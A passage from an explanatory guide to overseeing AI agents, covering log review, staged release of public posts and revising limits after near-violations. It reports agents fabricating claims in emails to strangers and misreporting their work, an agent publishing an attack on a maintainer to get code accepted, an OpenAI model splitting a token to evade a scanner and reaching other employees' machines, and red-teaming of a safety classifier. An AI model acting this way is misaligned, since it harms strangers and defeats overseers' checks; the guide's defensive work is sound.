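Tools for reviewing transcripts have multiplied. Dubois and colleagues use Inspect Scout, an open-source library for searching logs and running automatic checks on them. Docent lets a person question a language model about a set of transcripts, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used it with GPT-5 as the judge to analyse 2,184 transcripts. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that puts an agent's activities, events and model use on one timeline. The paper also lists LangSmith, Langfuse, Arize Phoenix, Weave and AgentOps as platforms for inspecting agents' records.

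*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's record against them. A similar approach could check compliance with the limits on wording that the harness can't test, such as the ban on promising dates.

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how much such readers miss. They took real coding sessions in which the user had objected to one of the agent's decisions and cut each session off just before the objection. They then asked eight models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, to identify the decision the user ought to check. The best score was 0.52 out of 1, even with software that organised the evidence for the model.

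Figures for agreement between software and people can flatter the software when the event is rare. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a detector looked for cases where an agent had genuinely verified its answer. The human reviewer found none in 75 of 81 records, so a detector that always answered "no" would have agreed with the reviewer 93% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with *kappa*,

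κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The detector's kappa was 0.29, only fair, and the reviewer could see its answers while deciding. Violations in a well-limited run should be rare too, so an operator who buys a log reader should ask how many known violations it found, and how many false alarms it raised, before asking about agreement.

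Models may also give the agent too much credit. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check 99 claims from agents' reports against the log. It judged 67% of them supported, compared with 36% when the claims were coded by hand.

For the issue-tracker agent, a model could check all 24 labels instead of 6 and add any it flags to the reading list. It shouldn't remove anything from the list of refused and outward-facing actions. The model also reads text written by strangers, so an issue could contain a line aimed at it.

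### What a clean week proves

Suppose the maintainers read every change the agent makes for seven nights and find no violation. That is 280 actions. If each action has the same chance p of being a violation, the chance of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

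The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. For 280 actions the bound is about 1.1%.

Medical researchers call this the *rule of three* and use it for side effects that didn't occur in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. An operator who wants 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6, which raises the bound for 280 actions to 1.6%.

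A clean week therefore can't exclude a violation every two or three nights.

| Clean nights | Actions | 95% upper bound on the rate | Violations still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 280 | 1.1% | One every 2 or 3 nights |
| 30 | 1,200 | 0.25% | One every 10 nights |
| 90 | 3,600 | 0.083% | One every 30 nights |
| 365 | 14,600 | 0.021% | One every 4 months |

Ruling out more than one violation in 30 nights therefore takes 3,600 clean actions, or 90 nights. In general, ruling out more than one violation in N nights takes about 3N clean nights, whether the agent makes 40 changes a night or 400.

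Even these bounds assume that the reader saw every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a report lists zero events, readers should ask how thorough the search was. In the Python study, people fixed only 39% of hidden mistakes. If the maintainers noticed violations at that rate, the bound after a clean week would be 3/(0.39 × 280), or 2.7%, which is about one violation a night. Only entries that someone read count toward the bound. With a sample of 6 labels a night, a clean week covers 42 labels, and the bound of 7% allows nearly two wrong labels every night.

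The calculation also assumes that actions are independent, but an agent's mistakes tend to cluster. One misread instruction or planted issue can spoil a whole night's work. Seven clean nights still put an upper bound of about 35% on the share of bad nights, but they provide no evidence of how many violations a bad night would contain.

Conditions also have to stay the same. A new model version, a changed prompt or an extra tool restarts the count, which is why the log records the version. 90 nights is a long time to keep all three unchanged. Dry-run nights don't count towards the 90, because the agent didn't encounter the results of its actions. A clean record also can't measure the rate of attacks from someone who hasn't yet found the project.

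So the record can justify only actions that the project can tolerate going wrong every few nights. Labels qualify, since a wrong one takes a click to fix. For assignments, the maintainers rely on the cap of 16 a night, and for all actions combined, they rely on the caps of 60 a night and 10 an hour. Posting a confidential report in a public thread would be intolerable even once in ten years, and it would take about thirty years of clean logs to rule out that rate from the log alone. The project therefore has to rely on the agent's lack of access to those reports.

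## Releasing the agent's output to the public in stages

So far, the issue-tracker agent's replies have gone into a queue that only the maintainers read. The maintainers chose to work with an agent and know how to undo its mistakes. A stranger who reports a crash hasn't agreed to this, and may spend an evening following a wrong instruction because they trust the project's own tracker.

People can also copy public text, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The blog AI Weirdness argues that an agent is no longer sandboxed once it can email real people or post on other people's websites. Isolating the agent's computer protects the operator's files but not the people who receive the agent's messages.

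Those people also bear most of the burden. In *Laying it on thick*, Sloan (2026) reports a sharp increase in emails that look as if someone asked an AI to find 500 people and write each of them a customised message about a new project. The request takes the sender a minute, but if each recipient spends a minute reading, together they spend more than eight hours.

### Six stages

In a *staged rollout*, the operator widens an agent's reach step by step, and each step depends on the record of the one before. For public text the steps could look like this:

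| Stage | What happens to a post | Needed before it starts | Needed before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The harness logs the text and sends it nowhere | Working limits | People have read the drafts and found nothing forbidden |
| Private drafts | People inside the project see the text but write their own replies | A private channel and someone who reads it | People would have sent most drafts without changing a fact |
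| Approval | Software publishes the post once a person approves it | A named reviewer, a deputy, and no way for the agent to publish directly | A long run of one kind of post that needed no correction |
| Delayed release | Software publishes the post after a wait, unless a person stops it | A person on duty and a stop button that someone has tested | Another long run, with nothing stopped and no complaints |
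| Narrow posting | Software publishes a few posts of one kind, which nobody has to read first | A daily cap and a check that the post really is of that kind | Months without a fault, and a good reason to want more |
| Wider release | Software publishes more kinds of post, and people read a sample later | A separate record for each kind | |

The biggest step is from approval to delayed release, because a post that nobody looks at will now be published instead of staying in the queue.

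An agent's independence can be divided into five levels, and each kind of action needs its own level. At the first, a person does the work. At the second, the agent suggests and a person acts. At the third, the agent acts once a person has approved. At the fourth, it acts alone within set limits and passes the exceptions to a person. At the fifth, it acts alone and people check afterwards. The issue-tracker agent already labels issues at the fourth level, but its public replies are at the third. A thousand good labels would not justify dropping that approval, because they are not evidence about the quality of its replies.

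### AI Village and the emails to strangers

AI Village is an experiment by the non-profit Sage in which agents built on different companies' models pursue open-ended goals together. Each agent has a computer and a Google account with email. According to the timeline on AI Digest, the project's website, the operators asked the agents on 20 October 2025 to reduce global poverty, and on 3 November to create a popular puzzle game. Both times the agents began emailing strangers to promote what they had made.

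Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person. Most of the emails contained false statements. One charity, Heifer International, had politely declined the agents' tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. One agent described the refusal to the others as "social proof", and tens of emails later another was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide.

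In the puzzle campaign, most of the agents started out accurate but became inaccurate after about 5 to 10 emails. An operator who reviewed only the first three emails from these agents would have approved accurate ones, then released the later inaccurate ones without review.

On 22 December the operators asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could in a week. An act was supposed to count only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it, but the agents counted sent emails. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports a tally of 157 acts by Christmas Day, with one confirmed positive response. AI Digest warns that this summary, written by a language model, may contain inaccuracies.

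One of the recipients was Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the event from the project's public data. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it had found Pike's address in the record of a code change on GitHub. Six minutes later it reported that it had sent the thank-you email. Pike responded furiously in public. Guido van Rossum, who wrote only "Stop," and another well-known programmer complained directly.

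The next day, the operators told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents then turned to preparing contributions to open-source projects, and 37 minutes after the first ban the operators also banned them from proposing code changes or commenting on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, told Willison that they probably should have changed the prompt when the agents began emailing organisations during the poverty goal, about two months earlier. Binksmith also defended giving agents email accounts, because the project wants to see how well they do real tasks such as organising an event. That's a fair reason to give them email, but they could do those tasks with their emails reviewed before sending.

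The project at first went straight from an agent that could write an email to wide release. It has since added the approval stage. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent must now submit the recipient and text of any outreach to people, and the operators approve it only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Agents still don't need approval to answer people who wrote first or to contact AIs elsewhere. If the operators refuse, the software prompts the agent not to proceed, so the limit is still an instruction in the prompt. Willison notes that some reliance on the prompt is unavoidable in this set-up, since an agent with an open computer could register for another email account.

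A simpler limit, such as a volume cap, could have helped in December, depending on how the operators set it. Pike's email was that agent's third of the day, so a cap of three a day per agent would have allowed it, and ten agents could still have sent 150 emails in the five-day week. A cap of three a day for the whole group would have allowed 15. Limiting recipients to people who had written first would have stopped nearly all of the emails. A delay before sending would probably have done little. The operators say they normally send the agents only one to four steering messages a week because they want to see what the agents do alone, and people who have decided not to intervene are unlikely to watch a queue.

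Exemptions in a recipient list also need care. In March 2026 the operators asked the agents to contact AI agents outside the project. According to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), the project's agents opened more than 20 issues on outside projects in the first 30 minutes. Those outside projects build agents, but people presumably read their issue trackers.

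Other operators seem to set no limits on whom their agents can contact. Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, reprints an email from a sender that claims to be an autonomous agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The sender said it had three rules, which barred it from borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents and claiming to be human but did not restrict whom it could write to.

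### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, closed the proposal. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had published accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post, which was about 1,100 words long, as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

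The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. They had set the agent up in OpenClaw to find and fix bugs in scientific software, with scheduled jobs for checking mentions, proposing changes and answering comments. They also had it write a public blog about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

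The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. (One sentence in the denials reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing.) After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running. The agent ran for six days after the attack.

It is still unclear how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that it wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. The account was active on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared 8 hours in, which supports the first explanation. But the operator could have sent instructions at any time during that period, nobody outside has seen the agent's full log, and an anonymous statement is hard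 to check. Shambaugh's odds are one person's judgement, and he was the target, though he also sets out the evidence against the explanation he prefers.

If the operator's account is true, the missing stage was approval. The agent had been bringing comments to the operator, which gave the operator a chance to approve its responses, but the operator told it to stop asking. The operator had also combined the agent's reports on its work with its public writing, which should be in separate channels. The operator could have learned just as much from a private blog.

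A rule about content could have worked here, since software can easily hold any post that names someone who has just rejected the agent's work. A volume cap would not have helped, because one post did the damage, and a recipient list doesn't fit a blog, which anyone can read. A delay would have helped only if posts stayed unpublished until someone read them. This operator wasn't reading the posts, so a 30-minute wait would most likely only have delayed the attack. If the operator ordered the attack, no limit set by the operator would have prevented it.

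The operator ran the agent on a sandboxed machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking, but nothing similar protected Shambaugh. The harm spread beyond the original post when the news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations attributed to him that its reporter's AI tool had made up. The site then retracted the article.

Willison considers this case significantly worse than AI Village's emails, because those agents weren't attacking anyone's reputation to get code accepted. One cause of both incidents was that no person reviewed the messages before the agents sent them.

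### Moving up, moving down and letting permission lapse

Evidence for moving an agent to the next stage has to come from posts of the same kind, on real issues, read by a reviewer who could have rejected them. At the approval stage, the software should record whether the reviewer approved each post unchanged, altered the wording, corrected a fact or rejected it. Factual corrections and rejections matter most. The reviewer should also see posts from late in a run, because the emails from AI Village's agents got worse as the agents went on.

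A lack of complaints, limited harm and an agent's own count of its work do not show that it is ready for a wider release. When AI Village's agents got no answer to their thank-you emails, they took the silence as encouragement. The autumn emails did limited harm because most of the addresses were wrong, so the limited harm doesn't show that the agents were fit to send them. An agent's own count can also be wrong. In March, the agents repeatedly reported opening issues that did not exist.

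One person, or the software alone, should be able to lower an agent's stage immediately, but raising it should require a written record and a named person's decision. AI Village published its account of the false emails on 21 November but didn't ban unsolicited email until 26 December, after the complaints. If the operators had required approval for emails from November, they could have stopped the Christmas emails without ending the experiment.

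Permission should also expire, because it is based on the agent's past record and the agent may have changed since. MJ Rathbun's instructions were in a file that the agent was encouraged to edit. According to Shambaugh, the operator didn't know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. By February, an agent approved in its first week might have been following different instructions.

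A new model can also change an agent's behaviour, sometimes by making it more cautious. AI Village reports that agents running GPT-5.6 models restrict their own outreach more than their prompts require. One filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, although its goal was to contact other agents.

When the agent's permission expires, the software should return the agent to the approval stage until somebody renews the permission. If everyone forgets, the project loses some time, but no unreviewed post goes out.

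### The issue-tracker agent's first public replies

These figures are invented. The agent drafts 7 replies a night, or 49 a week. About 3 of the 7 ask for missing details, such as the software version or the steps that caused the crash. The maintainers decide that only these requests might one day go out unreviewed. The harness assembles them from fixed sentences, and the agent chooses only the issue and which details to ask for, so the agent can't use them to promise a date, describe a security hole or insult anybody.

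| Stage | Length | What reaches the public | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 1 week, 49 replies | Nothing | No promised dates or security details |
| Private drafts | 2 weeks, 98 replies | Only what maintainers write themselves | At least 80 drafts need no factual change |
| Approval | About 7 weeks, 150 requests for details | All replies that a maintainer approves | No request corrected or rejected |
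| Delayed release | About 7 weeks, another 150 requests | Up to 5 requests a day, 2 hours after a maintainer opens the queue; other replies after approval | No request stopped, and no complaints |
| Narrow posting | 90 days, then renewal | Up to 3 requests a day, after 30 minutes; everything else after approval | |

The agent takes about 17 weeks to reach narrow posting if it never fails a condition. By then the maintainers will have read 300 requests without finding a mistake, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate.

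At narrow posting, the agent can publish 15 requests a week without approval, so at the upper bound it would publish a wrong one about every seven weeks. A wrong request might ask for a version number that the person had already given. The other 6 requests a week still need approval, which gives the maintainers a regular sample of the same kind of post.

The 30-minute delay starts when the maintainer on duty opens the queue, not when the agent writes the draft. Otherwise, a request written at 03:00 would finish its delay by 03:30 and go out as soon as the publishing window opened at 09:00, before anybody had seen it. If the maintainer opens the queue at 09:00, the first request goes out at 09:30, and if nobody opens it that day, nothing goes out.

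Just before publishing, the harness checks that the issue is still open and public, that nobody has answered in the meantime and that no maintainer has added the "no agent" label. The post comes from an account named after the project and states that software wrote it. Willison mentions people who were outraged at Anthropic over the emails signed "Claude Opus 4.5", although Anthropic had no part in running the experiment.

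The following events move the agent down:

| Event | Where public posting goes |
|---|---|
| A draft or post contains confidential text or attacks a person | Recording, for every kind of reply |
| A post appears outside the approved channels | Recording, for every kind of reply |
| Someone asks the agent to stop or complains about a post | Approval; the agent doesn't write to that person again |
| A maintainer stops or corrects two requests within 30 days | Approval |
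| The model, the prompt or a tool changes | Approval, and the count of 300 restarts |
| 90 days pass without renewal | Approval |

The first row applies even if a maintainer catches the draft. A confidential report should never have reached the agent, so if its text appears in a draft, another limit has failed.

### What review and delay cost

If a maintainer takes two minutes over each reply, approving all 49 takes 98 minutes a week. Narrow posting lets 15 of them skip approval, which saves half an hour. That's a small saving for four months of record keeping, and a project of this size could reasonably keep approving every reply indefinitely. With ten times as many issues and proportionally higher caps, the saving would be five hours a week. Having fewer replies to check may also improve the review, since testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as the prompts went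 on.

The person waiting for an answer hardly notices the delay. Someone who reports a crash at 23:00 hears back at 09:30 the next morning. The delay accounts for only half an hour of that wait, and the publishing window accounts for most of the rest.

How much protection the delay gives depends on the people:

share of bad posts stopped = chance that someone looks in time × chance that they recognise the fault

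If a maintainer reads the waiting requests on half of all days and recognises 39% of faults, the rate at which people fixed the hidden mistakes in the Python study, the delay stops about one bad post in five. It should stop a larger share of obvious faults, such as three identical requests on one issue, and it allows time for an alarm or a colleague's warning to arrive. But the fixed sentences and the cap of three a day protect strangers more than the delay does.

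Releasing requests for details without review seems a fair trade. At the upper bound, the maintainers save about three and a half hours for each faulty post, which irritates a stranger for a minute. Releasing the other 28 replies a week unreviewed would save another 56 minutes, but these explain how to fix or avoid a problem, and a wrong one could lead a user to delete their own data. The maintainers therefore keep approving them by hand.

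## Revising the limits after near-violations

The maintainers guessed at the issue-tracker agent's caps, hours and channels before it had worked a real night, and some of these limits will turn out to be wrong. The maintainers can learn which ones from *near-violations*, events in which the agent almost broke a limit, broke one without doing harm, or tried to break one and the software stopped it.

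### What to collect

Refused attempts are the easiest near-violations to collect, because the harness logs each one with the rule it applied. Either the agent or the rule may have been at fault, and a maintainer usually can't tell which from the log entry alone.

Before the maintainers can collect actions that fall just inside a limit, they have to define "just inside". They might choose anything within 10% of a cap or within five minutes of the end of a window (invented figures). The cap is 48 labels, so a night with 44 would count. With a 15-minute margin, the agent's own report would count every night, because the harness prompts for it at 05:45.

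The collection should also include permitted actions that a careful reviewer would have refused. These actions trigger no rule, so a person has to notice them. Anthropic gathered its 52 examples of overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

Near-violations can be common even when an agent completes its tasks correctly, so an operator who looks only at results would overlook them. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses Rabinovich and colleagues' definition of a near miss, in which an agent finishes a task correctly but makes a change without first doing a check that the policy required. In simulated customer-service tasks that a basic agent completed successfully, 25.4% of its changes for an airline and 47.6% of its changes for a shop lacked a required check.

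Harmless violations are easy to forget because nobody complains about them. If an agent replies outside its permitted hours and the reply happens to be correct, the recipient is pleased to have an answer.

### Near misses in aviation

In October 1974 a United Airlines flight narrowly avoided a crash, and the airline shared the incident only within the company. Six weeks later, TWA Flight 514 crashed after a misunderstanding between its crew and air traffic control. Koteskey explains in *ASRS Reporting* that there was no way at the time to pass United's experience on to TWA.

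The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. A year later NASA took over handling the reports, so that pilots wouldn't have to confess to the agency that could punish them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, with exceptions for crimes, accidents and people with a recent violation. By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports.

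A single report can be enough to prompt a fix. One pilot reported that a patch of concrete beside a runway in Los Angeles looked like a taxiway, and the airport agreed to enlarge and move the painted X on it. Koteskey quotes Charlie Billings's view that the value of incident reports comes from studying the stories closely, and that counting the reports is of little use.

The harness logs everything an agent attempts, so collecting its near-violations doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report them, as it does with pilots. Maintainers can also check the action log against the tracker's own history, whereas NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA doesn't verify the reports it receives. But a pilot can explain what they saw and believed. An agent's explanation may be invented, as when Replit's agent claimed to have panicked, so the maintainers have to work from its actions.

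The promise not to punish is still useful for the people around the agent. A maintainer who entered the wrong time zone should be able to say so without being blamed. Sharing reports between projects is harder because each operator keeps its own log, so another project with the same model can repeat the same mistake. In a presentation on cybersecurity, NASA (2021) noted that understanding a problem sometimes takes a large number of reports, which a project with a few events a week won't have.

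Collecting reports doesn't help if nobody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that data had shown repeated close encounters near the airport, but that the FAA hadn't taken timely action.

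The way people reported and classified events also hid some of the warning. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) says that one reporting programme received about 18 pilot reports a year of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport. Position data showed helicopters on two routes passing within 500 feet of airplanes 5.6 times a month, or about 67 times a year. Another system produced 874 automatic reports of possible risks around the airport, and the FAA's reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. The reviewers mostly asked whether anyone had broken a regulation, and they differed in what they considered close.

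The NTSB recommended an objective definition of a close encounter, and for the same reason the maintainers should set their margins before reading the log. Wide margins can also cause too many false alarms. Homendy cites an estimate that 81–87% of the conflict alerts controllers receive are a nuisance, and warns that so many can dull their response to a real one.

### From an event to a changed limit

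The maintainer first uses the log to establish what the agent had read, what it tried to do, which rule applied, and what the agent did next. Then the maintainer decides what was at fault.

| Verdict | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Rule missing | The agent did something harmful or risky that no limit covered | Add a limit |
| Rule too loose | The harness allowed something a reviewer would have refused | Lower the value or narrow the target |
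| Rule too strict | The harness refused something the work needs | Widen the limit by the smallest step that covers the work |
| Rule sound | The harness refused what it should | Leave the limit alone |
| Task badly set | The agent couldn't do what the prompt asked within its limits | Rewrite the task |

The last verdict is easy to overlook. An agent whose saved prompt is to make sure everybody has an answer by morning will keep trying to post replies even if it can't. Tightening the limits wouldn't help, and loosening them would be worse.

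The maintainers should change one parameter at a time. If they change three and the refusals stop, they won't know which change stopped them or which one they could reverse. *ActGov* (2026) uses a language model to revise an agent's rules and instructs it to keep each revision small enough to audit. The model may not write a rule for a single example. It may add permissions only as narrow exceptions, and rules that deny an action override those exceptions.

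After changing a limit, operators should replay the near-violation along with a set of ordinary tasks. *VEPA* (2026), another system for revising agents' rules, has to balance repairing new failures against preserving what already worked. A language model proposes the new rules, and VEPA accepts them only if they pass fixed checks and replays.

The maintainers can replay an event in two ways. They can run the recorded tool calls through the new rules, which takes seconds and always gives the same answer because the rules are ordinary software. Or they can give the agent the same issues again and see what it does. This also tests changes to the prompt or the model, but the agent may act differently each time. Ten clean reruns are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for clean nights.

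Finally, the maintainer records the reason for the change, a date for reviewing it, and the name of the person who will do the review. FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter routes near Reagan National, but the FAA couldn't produce any record of one. The NTSB listed the failure to review routes and data regularly as part of the probable cause of the collision.

### OpenAI's pause and replay

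OpenAI went through a similar sequence in 2026 with the long-running internal model that had posted its results to a public contest. In a separate incident, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that evaluated submissions. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, so the complete token never appeared in the text. It stated that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

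OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like these. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives three examples:

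- The model started a second coding agent in a mode that skips approvals and the sandbox, although the job didn't need it.
- While looking for a missing resource, it logged in to other machines on a shared cluster under its user's name and tried, without success, to reach some that belonged to other employees.
- When its commands kept hanging, it ran one that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out.

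A low severity rating seems too lenient for the last of these, because only a timeout stopped it. An operator should record it as a near-violation and ask which limit should have blocked the command.

OpenAI restored limited access after the replay, and on 20 July it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The replay is limited evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI gives no counts, and it acknowledges that the model wouldn't necessarily attempt the same bad action again, partly because the reconstructed environments were imperfect. If a replay produced no violation, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may not have attempted the action. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it kept any of the replayed incidents out of its work on the safeguards. If it didn't, the replay shows only that the safeguards work on the cases they were designed for.

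### Testing a fix on unfamiliar cases

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, avoided this problem in a two-week exercise on the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of the attacks that the classifier missed. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested it again on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to.

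On this held-out set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it used to catch. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figures include attacks Anthropic had seen, so the held-out result is better evidence that the fix works on new cases.

Suppose the classifier had also started with a 12% miss rate on the held-out attacks, missing 120 of 1,000. With the fix, it would catch 60 of those 120 but miss about 18 of the 880 it had caught before, leaving 78 misses, or nearly 8%. Anyone who tested the fix only on the earlier misses would not have found those 18.

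Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate in real use. Anthropic doesn't report whether the stronger classifier blocked more harmless actions in this exercise, which an operator would want to know before leaving an agent unattended overnight. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) proposes repeating such tests when a new version of a monitor comes out or when models become riskier. Apollo sells a monitoring product, so it has a commercial interest in that advice, but a test of an old version is weak evidence about a new one.

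Small projects can do something similar without hiring anyone. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes how developers revise a data-leak filter's written policy. They edit the policy, check that the edit hasn't made earlier results worse, lock the file, and then test it once on hidden cases. For the issue-tracker agent, one maintainer can write the fix while another, who hasn't seen it, writes the test cases.

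### One week of the issue-tracker agent

In an invented week, the agent makes its usual 280 changes and messages, and the maintainers record nine near-violations. Six of these were calls that the harness refused and the agent never carried out, so nine in 280 isn't an error rate. The nine events also have only three causes.

Five were blocked attempts to post in the security contacts' private chat channel. During the week, strangers opened public issues that seemed to describe security holes. According to the project's documentation, whoever sorts issues should alert that channel at once. The agent tried, but the channel wasn't on its list. It shouldn't have taken a destination from the documentation, but it does need this channel for its work. The security contacts live in several time zones, and without an alert, a hole described publicly at 23:00 stays visible until a maintainer reads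 the report in the morning. The maintainers decide that the limit is too strict.

Three of the cases came from one time-zone error. A maintainer in New York had entered the publishing window in UTC during the summer. When the clocks went back, the window moved from 09:00–16:00 to 08:00–15:00 local time. Three replies that a maintainer approved between 15:00 and 16:00 waited overnight and went out at 08:00, an hour too early. The harness didn't refuse any of them, so the maintainers noticed only when they compared the times in the log with the table of limits.

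In the last near-violation, the agent tried to email a contributor who had written in an issue that the project could email them for a crash log. The harness refused the agent's call to the tracker's email function. This rule is sound because text in an issue shouldn't be able to open a new channel. A maintainer can write to the contributor instead.

| Parameter | Before | After | Effect | Review |
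|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts to the security contacts' channel | 0 | 2 a night; a fixed sentence and the issue number | Looser | Expires after 30 days unless a maintainer renews it |
| Publishing window | 13:00–20:00 UTC | 09:00–16:00 New York time | Still seven hours, at the intended time | The Monday after the next clock change |
| Emails by the agent | 0 | 0 | None | The next quarterly review |
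| All changes and messages | 60 a night | 60 a night | None | The next quarterly review |

Only the first change lets the agent do something new. The second restores the publishing window the maintainers had intended, and the email ban stays because it worked. If they had treated every refusal as a fault in the rules, they would have allowed email as well. They keep the new permission small by having the harness write the sentence, so a stranger might cause a false alarm but can't choose its wording.

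The maintainers considered hiding the email function from the model, which would have prevented the refused call. They leave it visible because repeated attempts to email people could be an early sign that someone is using issues to redirect the agent.

They then run the week's log through the new settings. Eight outcomes should differ: five alerts go through, and three replies go out on the afternoon a maintainer approved them. Any other difference would mean a change had affected more than they intended. A colleague adds some cases the others haven't seen, including a harmless issue that contains the word "exploit" and another issue with an instruction for the agent to post a link in the security channel.

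The log can't show how often the agent will use the channel once its posts succeed, so the maintainers also do a dry run on the week's issues. They first have to edit the saved prompt, which still lists the maintainers' chat as the agent's only chat channel. With the old prompt, an agent that follows its instructions would never send an alert.

### How revision goes wrong

Most requests to change a limit will be requests to loosen it, because people run into an overly strict rule every day but may not notice an overly loose one until it causes harm. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, the share of active Claude Code command-line users with a rule letting shell commands run without approval was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. It also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

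Repeated small increases can produce a limit that nobody chose. If the maintainers raised the cap of 48 labels a night by 10% each time the agent reached it, ten increases would take it to about 124. Keeping the original value in the table makes this drift visible. Giving each looser limit an expiry date also helps, because somebody then has to argue for it again.

Poor logs make this worse. Shen, Shan and Zhou's *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* examines how administrators fix cases where software wrongly refuses a legitimate user. They sometimes grant too much access, and one of the main reasons is that the log doesn't help them understand the refusal. A maintainer who sees only "post refused" may give the bot access to every channel, whereas one who sees the channel's name can add just that one.

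As the list of limits grows, some start to conflict. According to the documentation, security alerts should be sent at once, but the cap of 10 changes an hour could delay an alert for most of an hour on a busy night. *ActGov* resolves such conflicts cautiously by giving denials priority over permissions. A new permission may therefore have no effect, as when a broader ban overrode the AWS refund rule. The maintainers should test each new permission on a busy night's log as well as a quiet one.

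A week with no near-violations may only mean that the software failed to detect them. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of the failures it observed in simulated airline tasks were silent: the final database was wrong, but the tools had returned no error. *PolicyGuide* recorded no near misses in its telephone-company tasks, and says its measure was too limited there for the zeros to prove much. The maintainers can test their logging by making one forbidden call from the agent's account each week and checking that the refusal appears in the log.

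A rule written too narrowly around one incident misses variations of it. After the token incident, OpenAI could have updated its scanner to recognise tokens split into two pieces, but the model might then have used three pieces or encoded the token. Keeping the token out of the model's reach would have blocked all of these workarounds.

*FIRE* (2026) derives rules from agents' failures. It accepts a rule only if software can observe the failure as it develops and the rule has fired in a test that then succeeded. One of its rules deals with servers that stop when the agent closes the shell it started them from. The rule applies to any server the agent starts, because it checks how the agent launched the server and whether the agent tested it afterwards.

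The existing rule already blocks the issue-tracker agent from using email or a chat service, because neither is on the list of allowed destinations. If the maintainers had responded to the agent's email attempt with a much narrower rule, such as setting the harness to hide issues containing the words "email me", the next contributor might have asked for a chat message instead.

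## What limits set by hand cannot do

The maintainers base the issue-tracker agent's limits on what they can imagine, and correct those limits after events they notice. An action that nobody has imagined or noticed can get past both the limits and the corrections. Other failures can occur even when the operator foresaw the danger and wrote the right rule.

### Actions nobody foresaw

Unforeseen actions often start from ordinary requests. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. In another, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes on about two thousand machines in a cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode's classifier stopped both. A list of forbidden actions could easily have missed the billing case, because the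 task required assigning a role.

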